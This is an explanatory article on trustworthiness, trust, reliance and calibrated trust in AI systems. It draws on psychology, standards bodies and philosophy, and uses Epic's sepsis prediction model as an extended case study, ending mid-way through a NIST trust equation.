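# Trustworthiness, user trust and calibrated trust in AI systems

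## What trustworthiness, trust, reliance and stakeholder confidence mean

Research on trust in artificial intelligence (AI) covers how dependably a system works and what the people around it believe and do in response. It grew out of studies of trust between people at work and studies of pilots and plant operators using automatic equipment. Psychologists, computer scientists, philosophers and standards bodies now write on the subject, using the same words with rather different meanings. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review of the psychological research by Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), notes that "trust" can mean an opinion of a system's abilities, a willingness to rely on it, or the act of relying on it.

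To see how these terms differ, suppose a hospital installs a tool that reads patients' vital signs and laboratory results and sends an alert when someone seems likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. On the surgical wards, the tool flags 85 of every 100 patients who develop sepsis, early enough to treat them. On the maternity ward, where pregnancy shifts the normal range of heart rate and blood pressure, it flags only 60 of every 100.

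Those figures describe the tool's *trustworthiness*, and they would be the same if nobody had measured them. The maker has measured the first one and prints it in a brochure. A nurse on a surgical ward hasn't read the brochure, but she has formed an opinion of the tool from a few weeks of alerts. That opinion is the tool's *perceived trustworthiness*. Her willingness to let a patient's safety depend on the tool is *trust*, and skipping a round of checks because no alert has come is *reliance*. The hospital's safety officer never uses the tool but has to decide whether the maker's figure holds for this hospital. The degree to which she accepts it is *stakeholder confidence*. The patient has the most to lose from the tool's errors, but he may not know it exists and so neither trusts nor distrusts it.

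### Trustworthiness

ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), vocabulary TS 5723 from the two main international standards bodies, defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". Notes to the definition list characteristics that may count, including accuracy, reliability, robustness, safety, security, privacy and transparency. According to the notes, which ones apply depends on the product and sector, and verifiable includes being measurable and demonstrable by objective evidence. The wording comes from an advisory group that worked on it in 2018 and 2019, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Trustworthiness* (2026), the web page of the working group now in charge. A companion standard on the underlying concepts had reached only a draft ballot by October 2026, so the official vocabulary is still some way from settled.

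The definition ties trustworthiness to expectations, and the people in the hospital expect different things. The nurse wants few false alarms, the safety officer wants few missed cases, and the patient might care most about who sees his records. One tool can satisfy one of them and fail another. *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* (Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by defining trustworthiness relative to a scenario. A system is trustworthy in a given scenario when it meets the user's requirements for that scenario, and trustworthy without qualification only if it does so in every scenario it was designed for. If the sepsis tool was designed for the whole hospital, failing to meet users' requirements in one ward would mean it is not trustworthy without qualification.

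The requirement of verifiability is more awkward. A tool that catches 85 cases in 100 but whose maker kept no records doesn't meet the ISO/IEC definition, even though it serves patients as well as the same tool would with records. The requirement has a good practical reason, since buyers cannot act on an ability that nobody can demonstrate. But it makes "trustworthiness" cover both the system's ability and the evidence for that ability. Problems are easier to identify if trustworthiness means only the ability, in a stated task and setting, and evidence is considered separately.

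### Trust as an attitude and as a willingness

Much of the AI literature borrows its definition of trust from management theory. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of ...", based on the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the trusting party, whether or not that party can monitor or control them. Being vulnerable means having something to lose. This definition excludes much of what people loosely call trust. An employee whose boss always punishes the bearer of bad news can predict the boss's reaction, but keeps quiet rather than be vulnerable to it. A farmer who plants in the hope of rain takes a risk, but there is no other party to trust.

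In their influential review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help ..." when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. They follow a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness, which in this scheme is an intention. Lee and See prefer to define it as an attitude because a person's intention to use a machine also depends on workload and self-confidence, and a researcher who calls the intention "trust" may mistake those effects for effects of trust.

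Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, argue that the disagreement is mostly about labels. A driver may think that her navigation system picks good routes, weigh that opinion against what she expects from her usual road, and then be willing or unwilling to follow the system's suggestion. They call the opinion perceived trustworthiness and the willingness trust, which is how the word is used from here on. The two are harder to separate in data. Everett and colleagues note that many questionnaires ask people both whether they trust a system and whether it is reliable, and then treat the answers as a single attitude.

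Other usages can confuse readers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on how researchers measure these concepts, uses "actual trust" to mean the system's trustworthiness. Philosophers commonly hold that trust is reliance "plus some extra factor", a phrase *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) takes from Katherine Hawley, and some deny that a machine can be a proper object of trust. Either way, people form expectations about machines and act on those expectations.

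### From trustworthiness to reliance

An AI system has some actual trustworthiness, a person forms a perception of it, that perception influences trust, and trust influences reliance. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) describes this sequence, adding actual trustworthiness to the start of the model by Mayer and colleagues, which begins with perception. Each step is only a tendency, so a person may, for example, perceive a trustworthy system as untrustworthy, or the reverse.

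People can misjudge a system's trustworthiness because they can't observe it directly and must infer it from cues, such as a test score or a fluent answer. Schlicker and colleagues cite research in which people initially overestimated automated systems on certain tasks, and other research in which people underestimated an algorithm after seeing it fail. Observers perceive even a system's accuracy differently.

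A person may also think well of a system and still not trust it. In the model by Mayer and colleagues, perceived trustworthiness has three parts: ability, benevolence (whether the other party means well by the person trusting) and integrity (whether it keeps to principles that person accepts). Trust can suffer if any one of these seems to be lacking. If the nurse suspects that managers use the alert log to rank staff, she may not trust the system even if she believes its alerts are accurate. People also differ in their general propensity to trust. Some repeatedly trust where most people would see no reason to, and others hardly trust at all.

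Mayer and colleagues propose a threshold for the last link, from trust to reliance. A person compares her trust with the risk she perceives in the situation, apart from her beliefs about the trusted party, and acts if her trust is greater. The nurse might let the tool watch over a healthy patient after a hernia repair, but check a chemotherapy patient every half hour regardless of alerts. She trusts the tool equally in both cases, but doesn't rely on it in the second because the stakes are higher. Trust and risk have no common unit, so the threshold is better read as a description of weighing one against the other than as a formula. Practical obstacles can also prevent reliance. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to engage it, or who find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

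People can also rely on a system they do not trust. If the nurse has fourteen patients, she may go where the alerts send her despite a low opinion of the tool, because she cannot get round everyone. A hospital's heavy use of the tool may therefore reflect a shortage of staff rather than trust. Schlicker and colleagues note that time pressure and social conformity can produce behaviour that looks like trust but has another cause, and Mayer and colleagues add a lack of alternatives. There is some evidence of such gaps between trust and reliance with AI. Everett and colleagues describe a cross-cultural study, available as a preprint, in which participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones but changed their judgments by similar amounts after advice from either. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), on people seeking health information, cites experiments in which a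 task's complexity and uncertainty affected reliance on AI but not trust in it.

Someone who perceives a system accurately can still make a poor decision about when to rely on it, because they may misjudge the alternative. Wisniewski and colleagues give the example of a driver who judges her navigation system correctly but underrates her own ability to find the way, so she follows the system when she would do better to ignore it. The nurse could make the same mistake.

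### Contracts, risk and distrust

So far the nurse has trusted "the tool", which is too vague for something that does well on one ward and poorly on another. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) defines trust relative to a *contract*, which is a particular behaviour, stated or implied, that a person trusts the system to keep to. A system is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. A person trusts the system to that contract if she perceives it as capable of keeping it and accepts being vulnerable to what the system does.

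Jacovi and colleagues consider a model that sorts cases into two classes and is right half the time, no better than chance. If its errors have a pattern and an explanation reveals it, a user can tell when to accept the model's answers. For example, the model might be right for 80 of 100 people in one group and 20 of 100 in another, which still gives an overall accuracy of 50 per cent. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trust in a model's correctness is essentially a belief that one can tell its correct cases from its incorrect ones, and that overall performance matters less than people suppose.

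Correctness is only one contract that people may trust a system to uphold. They may also trust it not to discriminate by race, to keep data private, or to stay accurate on patients unlike those in its training data, and each of these requires different evidence. The psychologist Robert Hoffman, quoted by Jacovi and colleagues, was certain that his word processor would handle simple documents and equally certain that it would crash on long ones. A single rating of his overall trust in it would have meant very little.

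Trust in this account also requires risk. The person must believe that a bad outcome is possible but not certain. A loan officer who acts on an AI credit score takes such a risk, because the applicant may default. Someone who already knows the answer does not depend on the system and so entrusts nothing to it. This counts against experiments that ask volunteers whether they trust a model on a trivial task. Jacovi and colleagues sorted the seven data sets of ERASER, a benchmark for explainable language processing, by how much effort each task takes a person and how serious an error would be. They found at most two or three suitable for studying trust. The sorting was rough, since it used text length as a measure of effort, but a finer one would probably not make the trivial tasks suitable.

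Distrust is different from a lack of trust. A nurse who distrusts an AI tool believes it will fail her, so she chooses not to depend on it. A nurse who has heard nothing about the tool doesn't trust it either, but she has no bad opinion to overcome. Lee and See use "distrust" more broadly, for any trust that falls short of a system's capability. "Undertrust" is a clearer name for that, since a person can trust a system somewhat but still too little.

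### Calibrated trust and warranted trust

Trust is *calibrated* when its level matches the system's trustworthiness. *Overtrust* is trust above that level, and *undertrust* is trust below it. Lee and See add two properties. *Resolution* is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in the system's capability produces only a small change in trust. *Specificity* is how far trust attaches to particular functions or moments rather than to the system as a whole. A nurse who covers the whole hospital might expect the sepsis tool to catch about three cases in four on every ward. Her expectation could be close to right on average but too low for the surgical wards and too high for the maternity ward.

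Calibration concerns the level of trust, whereas Jacovi and colleagues ask what causes it. They call trust *warranted* when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Their test is to change, actually or hypothetically, the system's ability to keep the contract and see whether the person's trust changes with it. If it would not, the trust is unwarranted. They give the example of trust that comes from a well-designed interface. Good interfaces and good models often go together because a large budget pays for both, but the interface does not improve the model's predictions. They cite a study in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a clinical tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

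Two nurses on the same surgical ward both expect the tool to catch about 85 cases in 100. One has kept a tally of alerts and outcomes for a year. The other trusts the tool because she likes its crisp screen and reassuring colours, and her estimate happens to be the same. Their trust is equal and equally well calibrated. Then a faulty software update reduces the tool's catch rate on their ward to 60 cases in 100. The first nurse begins to see the drop in her tally and trusts the tool less. The screen looks as good as ever, so the second nurse's trust does not change. Her trust was unwarranted from the start, although it caused no problems before the update.

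Jacovi and colleagues treat "calibrated" as roughly synonymous with "warranted", but their definitions allow trust to be one without the other, as here. They note that people can place unwarranted trust in a trustworthy model and never be let down. Trust can also be warranted but poorly calibrated. A nurse who keeps a careful tally but tends toward pessimism might expect the tool to be right in 70 cases out of 100 when the true figure is 85, and still revise her estimate whenever the tool changes. Her trust is based on the tool's performance, but it is too low. The level of trust may be all that matters for a system that never changes. But an AI system's performance often changes, through updates or because the patients change, and trust that isn't based on performance is then likely to become miscalibrated without anyone noticing.

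### Misuse, disuse and the four combinations

Whether a system is trustworthy with respect to a contract is separate from whether a person trusts it to keep that contract, so four combinations are possible. For example, if the contract is that the sepsis tool catches at least 80 of every 100 cases, the tool may or may not meet that standard, and a user may or may not trust it to.

| | The nurse trusts the tool | The nurse does not trust the tool |
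|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy** (surgical wards) | Trust fits the facts. She can spend less time on routine checks. | Undertrust. She ignores good alerts, and the likely result is disuse. |
| **Not trustworthy** (maternity ward) | Overtrust. She takes silence for safety, and the likely result is misuse. | Her caution fits the facts. She keeps up her own checks. |

In *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022), Tim Miller draws a similar table and labels its cells warranted and unwarranted trust and distrust. He concludes that designers should try to avoid both mismatches and stop treating more trust as a success in itself. The labels are slightly generous, because the top left cell also includes the nurse who was persuaded by the screen. Warranted distrust, in the bottom right cell, is usually undervalued. Jacovi and colleagues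 regard it as what makes an imperfect system usable, since people who know where the system fails can still use it elsewhere.

The terms misuse and disuse come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who studied how people work with automation. *Misuse* is overreliance, which can lead people to stop monitoring properly or to make biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglect or underuse. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits.

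According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because designers overlook how rare the event is. In the hospital example, if 20 of 1,000 surgical patients develop sepsis, the tool flags 17 of them. If it also flags one in ten of the other 980, that adds 98 false alarms, and only about one alert in seven is real. The tool fulfils its contract to catch cases, but a nurse who answers seven alerts to find one sick patient may well start to ignore them. She may be judging the tool by another contract, that an alert should be worth responding to, and her low opinion of it could be accurate by that standard.

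Misuse and disuse describe reliance, so trust need not be the cause of either. An overworked nurse can misuse a tool she dislikes. Parasuraman and Riley use a separate term, *abuse*, for when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this will affect people's performance. If the hospital cut night staffing on the maternity ward because the tool was monitoring patients, the nurses there would rely on it too much whatever they thought of it.

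### Stakeholder confidence

The safety officer does not fit into any of the four cells because she is judging a claim. Stakeholder confidence is the degree to which an operator, regulator, insurer, affected person or other party accepts that a claim about a system is true. Engineers have long worked with a similar idea. *Systems and software engineering*, an ISO/IEC/IEEE standard vocabulary for assurance, deals with what counts as grounds for justified confidence. Developers present those grounds in an assurance case, which sets out claims about a system with the arguments and evidence for them. The 2025 edition offers the vocabulary for use in procurement, certification and accreditation, where the people deciding about a system may never operate it.

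A person can be highly confident in a claim that reflects badly on a system. A regulator may be close to certain that the sepsis tool misses 40 cases in 100 on the maternity ward, and ban it there for that reason. Confidence also doesn't require vulnerability. Jacovi and colleagues compare an expert who checks a model's reasoning to a teacher marking a pupil's work. The expert can establish that the model is trustworthy without depending on it. Similarly, the regulator can accept the maker's figure for the surgical wards without being willing to rely on the tool, since she hasn't been asked to rely on it.

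The sociologist Niklas Luhmann used "confidence" in another sense, which Mayer and colleagues adopt to distinguish confidence from trust. He meant the expectation of someone who does not consider any alternative, like a person who leaves home every morning without a weapon. A patient who has never heard of the tool may have this kind of confidence in the hospital, but a regulator cannot infer from it whether the patient would accept the maker's claim if he heard it.

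Some stakeholders do have something to lose, such as an insurer that pays for missed cases of sepsis. The insurer must decide whether it believes the maker's figure for how many cases the tool catches, and then whether to cover the hospital at a given price. More evidence may settle only the first question, since an insurer can accept that the tool catches 85 cases in 100 and still find the cost of the other 15 too high.

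## What makes an AI system worthy of trust

The insurer cares mainly about how many sepsis cases the tool catches. A hospital buying the tool would also ask whether it leaks patient records, whether it keeps working when the network is slow, and whether it serves some groups of patients worse than others. Public bodies have published several lists of properties that could matter.

### Three lists of characteristics

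ISO/IEC give fifteen examples of characteristics alongside their definition of trustworthiness. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists seven in its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023. The European Commission's expert group on AI published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in 2019. According to *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023), the group derived seven practical requirements from four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability.

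| | ISO/IEC | NIST | EU expert group |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Working as intended** | accuracy, reliability, robustness, resilience, availability, integrity, quality | valid and reliable; resilient | technical robustness and safety |
| **Harm and attack** | safety, security | safe; secure | technical robustness and safety |
| **Personal data** | privacy | privacy-enhanced | privacy and data governance |
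| **Openness and answerability** | transparency, accountability, authenticity | accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable | transparency; accountability |
| **Fair treatment** | no entry | fair, with harmful bias managed | diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
| **Human control and use** | controllability, usability | no separate entry | human agency and oversight |
| **Wider effects** | no entry | no separate entry | societal and environmental wellbeing |

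The ISO/IEC list covers information technology in general, which may be why it omits fairness. A sepsis tool could have excellent average accuracy and still perform badly for one ethnic group, and a buyer working only from that list might never check. The EU group's list gives the least space to technical properties, with accuracy and resistance to attack together making up only part of one of its seven requirements.

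Researchers tend to study the technical attributes of trustworthy AI. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang et al., 2025) reviewed 43 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and found that they focused mostly on attributes such as robustness and transparency, and much less on the social setting in which people use a system. It also concluded that the meaning of trustworthiness depends on who has the power to define it.

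None of the three lists assigns weights to its entries, although the entries can conflict. Zanotti and colleagues give the example of software that detects skin cancer from photographs. In tests, systems based on deep learning match or beat doctors, but nobody can reconstruct how they reach a particular diagnosis. A hospital may have to choose between a more accurate system and one whose reasoning a doctor can follow. Some of these systems also do significantly worse on dark skin. To check its own system for this, the hospital needs a record of each patient's skin tone, which some patients may not want it to keep for privacy reasons. Improving a system on one entry can therefore make it worse on another, and whether the change makes it more trustworthy depends on what people need it for.

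### The Epic sepsis model

Even a single characteristic, such as accuracy, varies with the task, population, setting and period. The sepsis model sold by Epic Systems, whose software more than half of US hospitals use, shows how much accuracy can vary.

Epic released the first version of its sepsis prediction model in 2018. The model calculated a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes and alerted staff when the score passed a threshold. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the chance that the model scores a patient who develops sepsis higher than one who doesn't, so guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. A team in Michigan then tested the model on about 38,500 stays at its own hospital and got an AUC of 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's 2021 announcement, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate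 than claimed*.

At the standard threshold, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33 per cent. It still raised alerts in 18 per cent of all hospital stays, and only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. Doctors had also caught most of the 843 cases it detected, and only 183 of those patients had not received antibiotics in time.

Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from two decisions about what to count. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use inconsistently, and it dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Because antibiotics were also one of the model's inputs, the model could get credit for flagging sepsis that a doctor had already detected. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and excluded scores from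 after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, a researcher on the team, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. In terms of contracts, Epic measured how well the model recognises patients whom doctors treat for sepsis, but a nurse needs a warning before treatment begins.

The model's performance also depends on the patient population. Researchers compared its performance at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from 2020 to 2022. It did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. This may be because sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems, in which case the model performs worst in the hospitals that need it most.

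The burden of alerts also changed over time while the model stayed the same. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts in the weeks before and after each health system's first case of COVID-19. Patient numbers fell by 35 per cent as hospitals cancelled planned surgery, but daily alerts rose by 43 per cent. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained. The study did not measure accuracy, and the patients who remained were sicker, so many of the extra alerts may have been correct. But a nurse can respond to only a limited number of alerts in a shift, and hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis rather than a new virus.

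### What has happened to the model since

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model that used a different statistical method and let each hospital tune the model to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems that had done this tuning. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the new version beat the old one at every site. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the vendor's figures were about right. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

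The new version still behaves very differently from one hospital to another. To compare the sites, the researchers set the alert threshold at each one so that the model caught 60 per cent of cases, which took a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer cases. At these settings, between 13 and 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis, and staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that began within the next 12 hours.

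The results also leave out some patients. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, because those scores are too erratic. The researchers therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count, who made up 30 per cent of all cases at Michigan. With them included, the model caught about 42 per cent of cases there rather than 60 per cent. Some of these patients were presumably so ill on arrival that an early warning would have added little. Still, accuracy and availability, both on the ISO/IEC list, conflict here, because disregarding the early scores makes the model more accurate but less available.

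An even larger difference can come from how researchers evaluate the model. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the new version, without local tuning, on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. They first evaluated it once per stay, as most studies do. For patients who developed sepsis, they used the highest score in the eight hours beforehand, and for everyone else, the highest score of the whole stay. This gave an AUC of 0.86. They then evaluated it hour by hour, checking whether the latest scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

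Tuttle and colleagues argue that the once-per-stay method overstates the model's accuracy. For example, it discards false alarms that occur long before a patient develops sepsis. The hour-by-hour method also involves arbitrary choices, such as how far ahead to look, and the drop is not always so steep. Judging every score separately with a 12-hour limit gave an AUC of 0.75 to 0.85 at the four health systems that had tuned the model. But the hourly figure is closer to what a nurse experiences, because she has to decide how to respond to each alert when it appears.

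The two studies also bear on whether hospitals should mute repeat alerts. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend muting them because they calculated that an eight-hour silence after each alert would greatly reduce the total. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same silence, the model's AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They suspect that early false alarms suppressed later alerts that would have come just before sepsis began. A hospital can therefore make the model much less trustworthy for one purpose by changing an alert setting, even if the model stays the same. Neither study measured whether the alerts save lives.

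Sepsis is hard to detect, and it is not unusual for a model's performance to vary as much as that of Epic's model. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites studies of automated sepsis alerts in emergency departments, in which sensitivity ranged from 10 to 100 per cent. A hospital can learn little from a sensitivity figure without knowing which patients it came from, what counted as sepsis and how many false alarms there were.

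### Whose standards count

The Epic results depend on facts about hospitals and patients. Schlicker and colleagues argue that a system's actual trustworthiness also depends on the standards of the person judging it. They separate a system's characteristics, such as being right in 85 per cent of cases, from its trustworthiness, which is how well those characteristics meet a given person's requirements. Suppose two doctors each require a diagnostic system to do better than they would alone. An accuracy of 85 per cent may be enough for a novice, while an expert might need 95 per cent. The same system would then be trustworthy for the novice but not for the expert, even if both knew everything about it.

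Other researchers treat trustworthiness as an attribute of the system alone. Mehrotra and colleagues place Jacovi and colleagues in this group, along with the philosophers Christoph Kelp and Mona Simion. Ordinary language partly supports this view because, as Zanotti and colleagues point out, people can sensibly call someone trustworthy without saying who trusts them.

The two views are closer than they look. Once someone states the contract in full, whether the system meets it is a matter of fact. The system does not meet the contract "right in at least 95 per cent of cases" for any user. It meets the contract "more accurate than this doctor" for the novice but not for the expert. That result depends on the doctor's accuracy, but it is not subjective. The doctors may also have chosen a poor contract. An expert who is right 95 per cent of the time could still benefit from a system that is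 right 85 per cent of the time, if it catches some of the cases she misses and she can tell which ones those are.

In another example from Schlicker and colleagues, two patients have the same standard: they want a system to classify melanoma, a skin cancer, with 90 per cent accuracy. The system is 95 per cent accurate on light skin and 80 per cent accurate on dark skin, so it meets the standard for the patient with light skin but not for the patient with dark skin. Someone who sees trustworthiness as a property of the system can easily accept this, provided that the contract names the population.

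The two views differ on who sets the contract. Schlicker and colleagues accept that a system becomes more trustworthy when people lower their standards, and they think lowering them can be sensible for someone who had expected near perfection. But their view would also let a company make its product trustworthy by persuading customers to expect less, which seems wrong if the product does them the same harm as before. Defenders of the opposite view have to explain why one set of standards is right. Whoever chooses the standards, whether the maker, a regulator or a standards body, may leave out something that matters to the people affected. It is safest to treat trustworthiness as a property of the system relative to a stated contract, and to argue separately about whether that contract is good enough.

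### Whether a machine can be trustworthy at all

Some philosophers think it is a mistake even to ask whether an AI system is trustworthy. Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group that wrote the EU guidelines, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" in 2019. As Zanotti and colleagues reconstruct the argument behind such objections, something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives, or goodwill, or moral obligations towards the person who trusts it. AI systems have none of these, so they cannot be trustworthy. On this view they can't be untrustworthy either, because neither word applies to things of this kind.

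Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, explain the intuition by comparing two failures. A person whose friend gives away a secret can reasonably feel betrayed and expect an apology, but nobody expects an apology from a light bulb that has stopped working. Philosophers variously describe the extra factor in trusting the friend as goodwill, commitment or responsibility.

In 2020, Mark Ryan concluded that people should stop talking about trustworthy AI and aim for reliable AI instead. Ori Freiman warned in 2023 that the term "trustworthy AI" may lead people to assign responsibility to machines, which cannot bear it, and so weaken human accountability. He still expected the term to stay in use. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* describes a charge of "ethics-washing" from some critics of medical AI, who say that talk of trust helps companies look ethical with little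 effort.

Zanotti and colleagues accept that machines lack goodwill, but reply that trust in AI need not be the same as trust in people. In their view, both kinds of trustworthiness require reliability and something more, and both matter because the person trusting is exposed to risk. For AI, the additional requirements are fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy. They argue that Ryan's "reliable AI" would leave these out, since a skin cancer detector can be reliable on average and still discriminate. This is a good reason to want more than reliability, but a weaker reason to call the result trustworthiness, because Ryan could simply ask for AI that is reliable, fair and transparent. Zanotti and colleagues admit that a different word could be used.

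Kelp and Simion dispute the argument's first premise instead. They hold that being trustworthy means being disposed to meet one's obligations, and that an artefact can have obligations because it has a function. A sepsis model's function is to warn of sepsis, so it ought to do so, much as a heart ought to pump blood, and neither needs goodwill. This account fits how engineers use the word and helps explain why different products need different characteristics. However, it has trouble with bad functions. A program built to cheat pensioners performs its function very well if it cheats them dependably. One could say that it is trustworthy relative to the fraudster's contract but not the pensioners', but then its function alone no longer determines whether it is trustworthy.

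Other accounts locate the extra factor in people. In one that Durán and Pozzi describe, trust in an AI system is really trust in its designers and developers. In Philip Nickel's account, trusting a system means giving it discretion over a decision, and its designers must answer for what people expect of it. Both accounts deal with Freiman's worry because responsibility stays with humans. But honest, well-meaning designers can still build a model that works badly on a maternity ward, so a hospital would need to check the model as well as the people who made it.

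The public does not seem to find the idea of trusting AI odd. Everett and colleagues cite a preprint in which participants said that "I trust the AI" was a natural and sensible thing to say, but "I trust the moon" and "I trust the number five" were not. If trusting AI were as obvious a category mistake as calling a number coloured, people would probably have noticed. However, the same participants thought that AI could have good intentions. Critics fear exactly this confusion, so the study supports their practical warning, although it weakens their claim about language.

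The objection does not affect trustworthiness understood purely as an ability, because an ability requires no motives. A critic may prefer to call that ability reliability, but the facts about the Epic model stay the same. The objection does show that benevolence and integrity, which are part of trustworthiness between people, apply much more easily to a company than to its software. Someone who wants to know whether a sepsis tool serves patients or the hospital's billing department should look at who designed it and what they were paid to achieve.

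### Trustworthiness and acceptable risk

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, aims to promote trustworthy AI mainly by sorting uses of AI according to risk. It bans a few uses, sets requirements for those it classes as high-risk, and leaves most others alone. Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that the EU has confused whether AI is trustworthy with whether its risks are acceptable. They think the Act rests on too simple an idea of trust and promises more than regulation can deliver, because people may still trust systems much more or much less than those systems deserve.

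The new version of the Epic model illustrates the difference. At a threshold where it catches 60 per cent of the cases it is able to score, a regulator could reasonably find the risk acceptable, provided that staff keep up their own checks and the alerts help some patients. But a nurse who took "acceptable" to mean that she could relax when no alert came would be seriously mistaken. Judging acceptability means weighing the remaining harm against the benefits and the alternatives, so a system that fails often may pass if nothing better exists. The judgement is also made on behalf of society as a whole, and the people who bear the risk may not be the ones who benefit and might have judged it differently.

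The best defence of the EU's approach is that a law needs a threshold that companies can know in advance, and it cannot set a separate one for every user. The Act also requires more than a tolerable level of risk, since high-risk systems must meet requirements on data quality, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, many of which resemble the expert group's list. A company that meets them has kept to a public contract, which has some value even to people who would have preferred a stricter one.

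This reply justifies the rules better than it justifies the label. Meeting the Act's requirements could be good evidence that a system is safe enough to sell for its intended purpose. But a hospital in Michigan could not use that evidence to decide where to set its threshold, or to estimate how many of its own patients the model will miss.

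## How people judge a system, and why unreliable ones can win trust

A nurse has to judge how reliable the sepsis tool is from its alerts, its screen, perhaps a brochure, and whether her colleagues complain about it. She cannot see that it catches only 60 of every 100 cases on the maternity ward. Some of the signs that people find most persuasive have little to do with how often a system is right.

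### From cues to a judgment

The Trustworthiness Assessment Model, which Schlicker and colleagues proposed in 2025, describes how people use such signs, or cues, to form an opinion of a system. It adapts older psychological theories about how people judge each other's personalities. People can't directly observe that a stranger is extraverted, but colourful clothes and constant talking are cues to it. The cues to a system's trustworthiness include a reported accuracy figure, the speed of an answer, a crash and a company logo.

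The individual level of the model covers how one person judges one system, and a further level covers how people pass their judgments on. The person will judge accurately only if the cues are relevant to the system's trustworthiness and available to her, and if she detects them and gives each the right weight.

A cue is relevant if it tends to go with actual trustworthiness. A hospital manager who picks a sepsis tool because its maker is well known is using a cue that is only weakly related to accuracy. A human-like manner may be unrelated to accuracy, since a developer can give that manner to any system, good or bad.

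Users may also be unable to see relevant cues. The maternity nurse would learn a good deal about the tool from knowing how many pregnant women were in its training data, but users often have no access to this information. Even if the maker publishes it, she still has to notice it. Schlicker and colleagues give the example of a description of the training data behind an inconspicuous hyperlink. A nurse in a hurry may miss the link.

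Finally, she may find a relevant cue and give it the wrong weight. Suppose she has read that the tool catches 60 in 100 cases of sepsis, but it caught all three cases that developed while she was working on the ward. Schlicker and colleagues cite studies in which lay people's opinions of a system depended more on a few personal experiences than on large-scale tests. Three catches in a row are weak evidence, because a tool that catches 60 per cent of cases would catch all three for more than one in five nurses who each saw three cases (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216).

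What people look for in a system depends on what they want from it. Someone who cares about privacy may read the terms of service that others accept unread. Schlicker and colleagues compare a person's standards to a checklist. For each item, the person may decide that the system meets the standard, decide that it doesn't, or leave the box empty because she can't tell.

According to Everett and colleagues, people form impressions of each other's competence and morality from minimal cues, often automatically, and irrelevant features such as attractiveness can mislead them. People extend the same habits to AI systems.

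The Trustworthiness Assessment Model is conceptual. It sorts errors of judgment by where they arise but doesn't predict how large they will be or which cue people will follow when several conflict.

### An equation for user trust

Stanton and Jensen (2021), in *Trust and Artificial Intelligence*, a draft report for NIST with the number NISTIR 8332, went further and wrote user trust as an equation:

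T(u, s, a) = f(UTP(u), PST(u, s, a))

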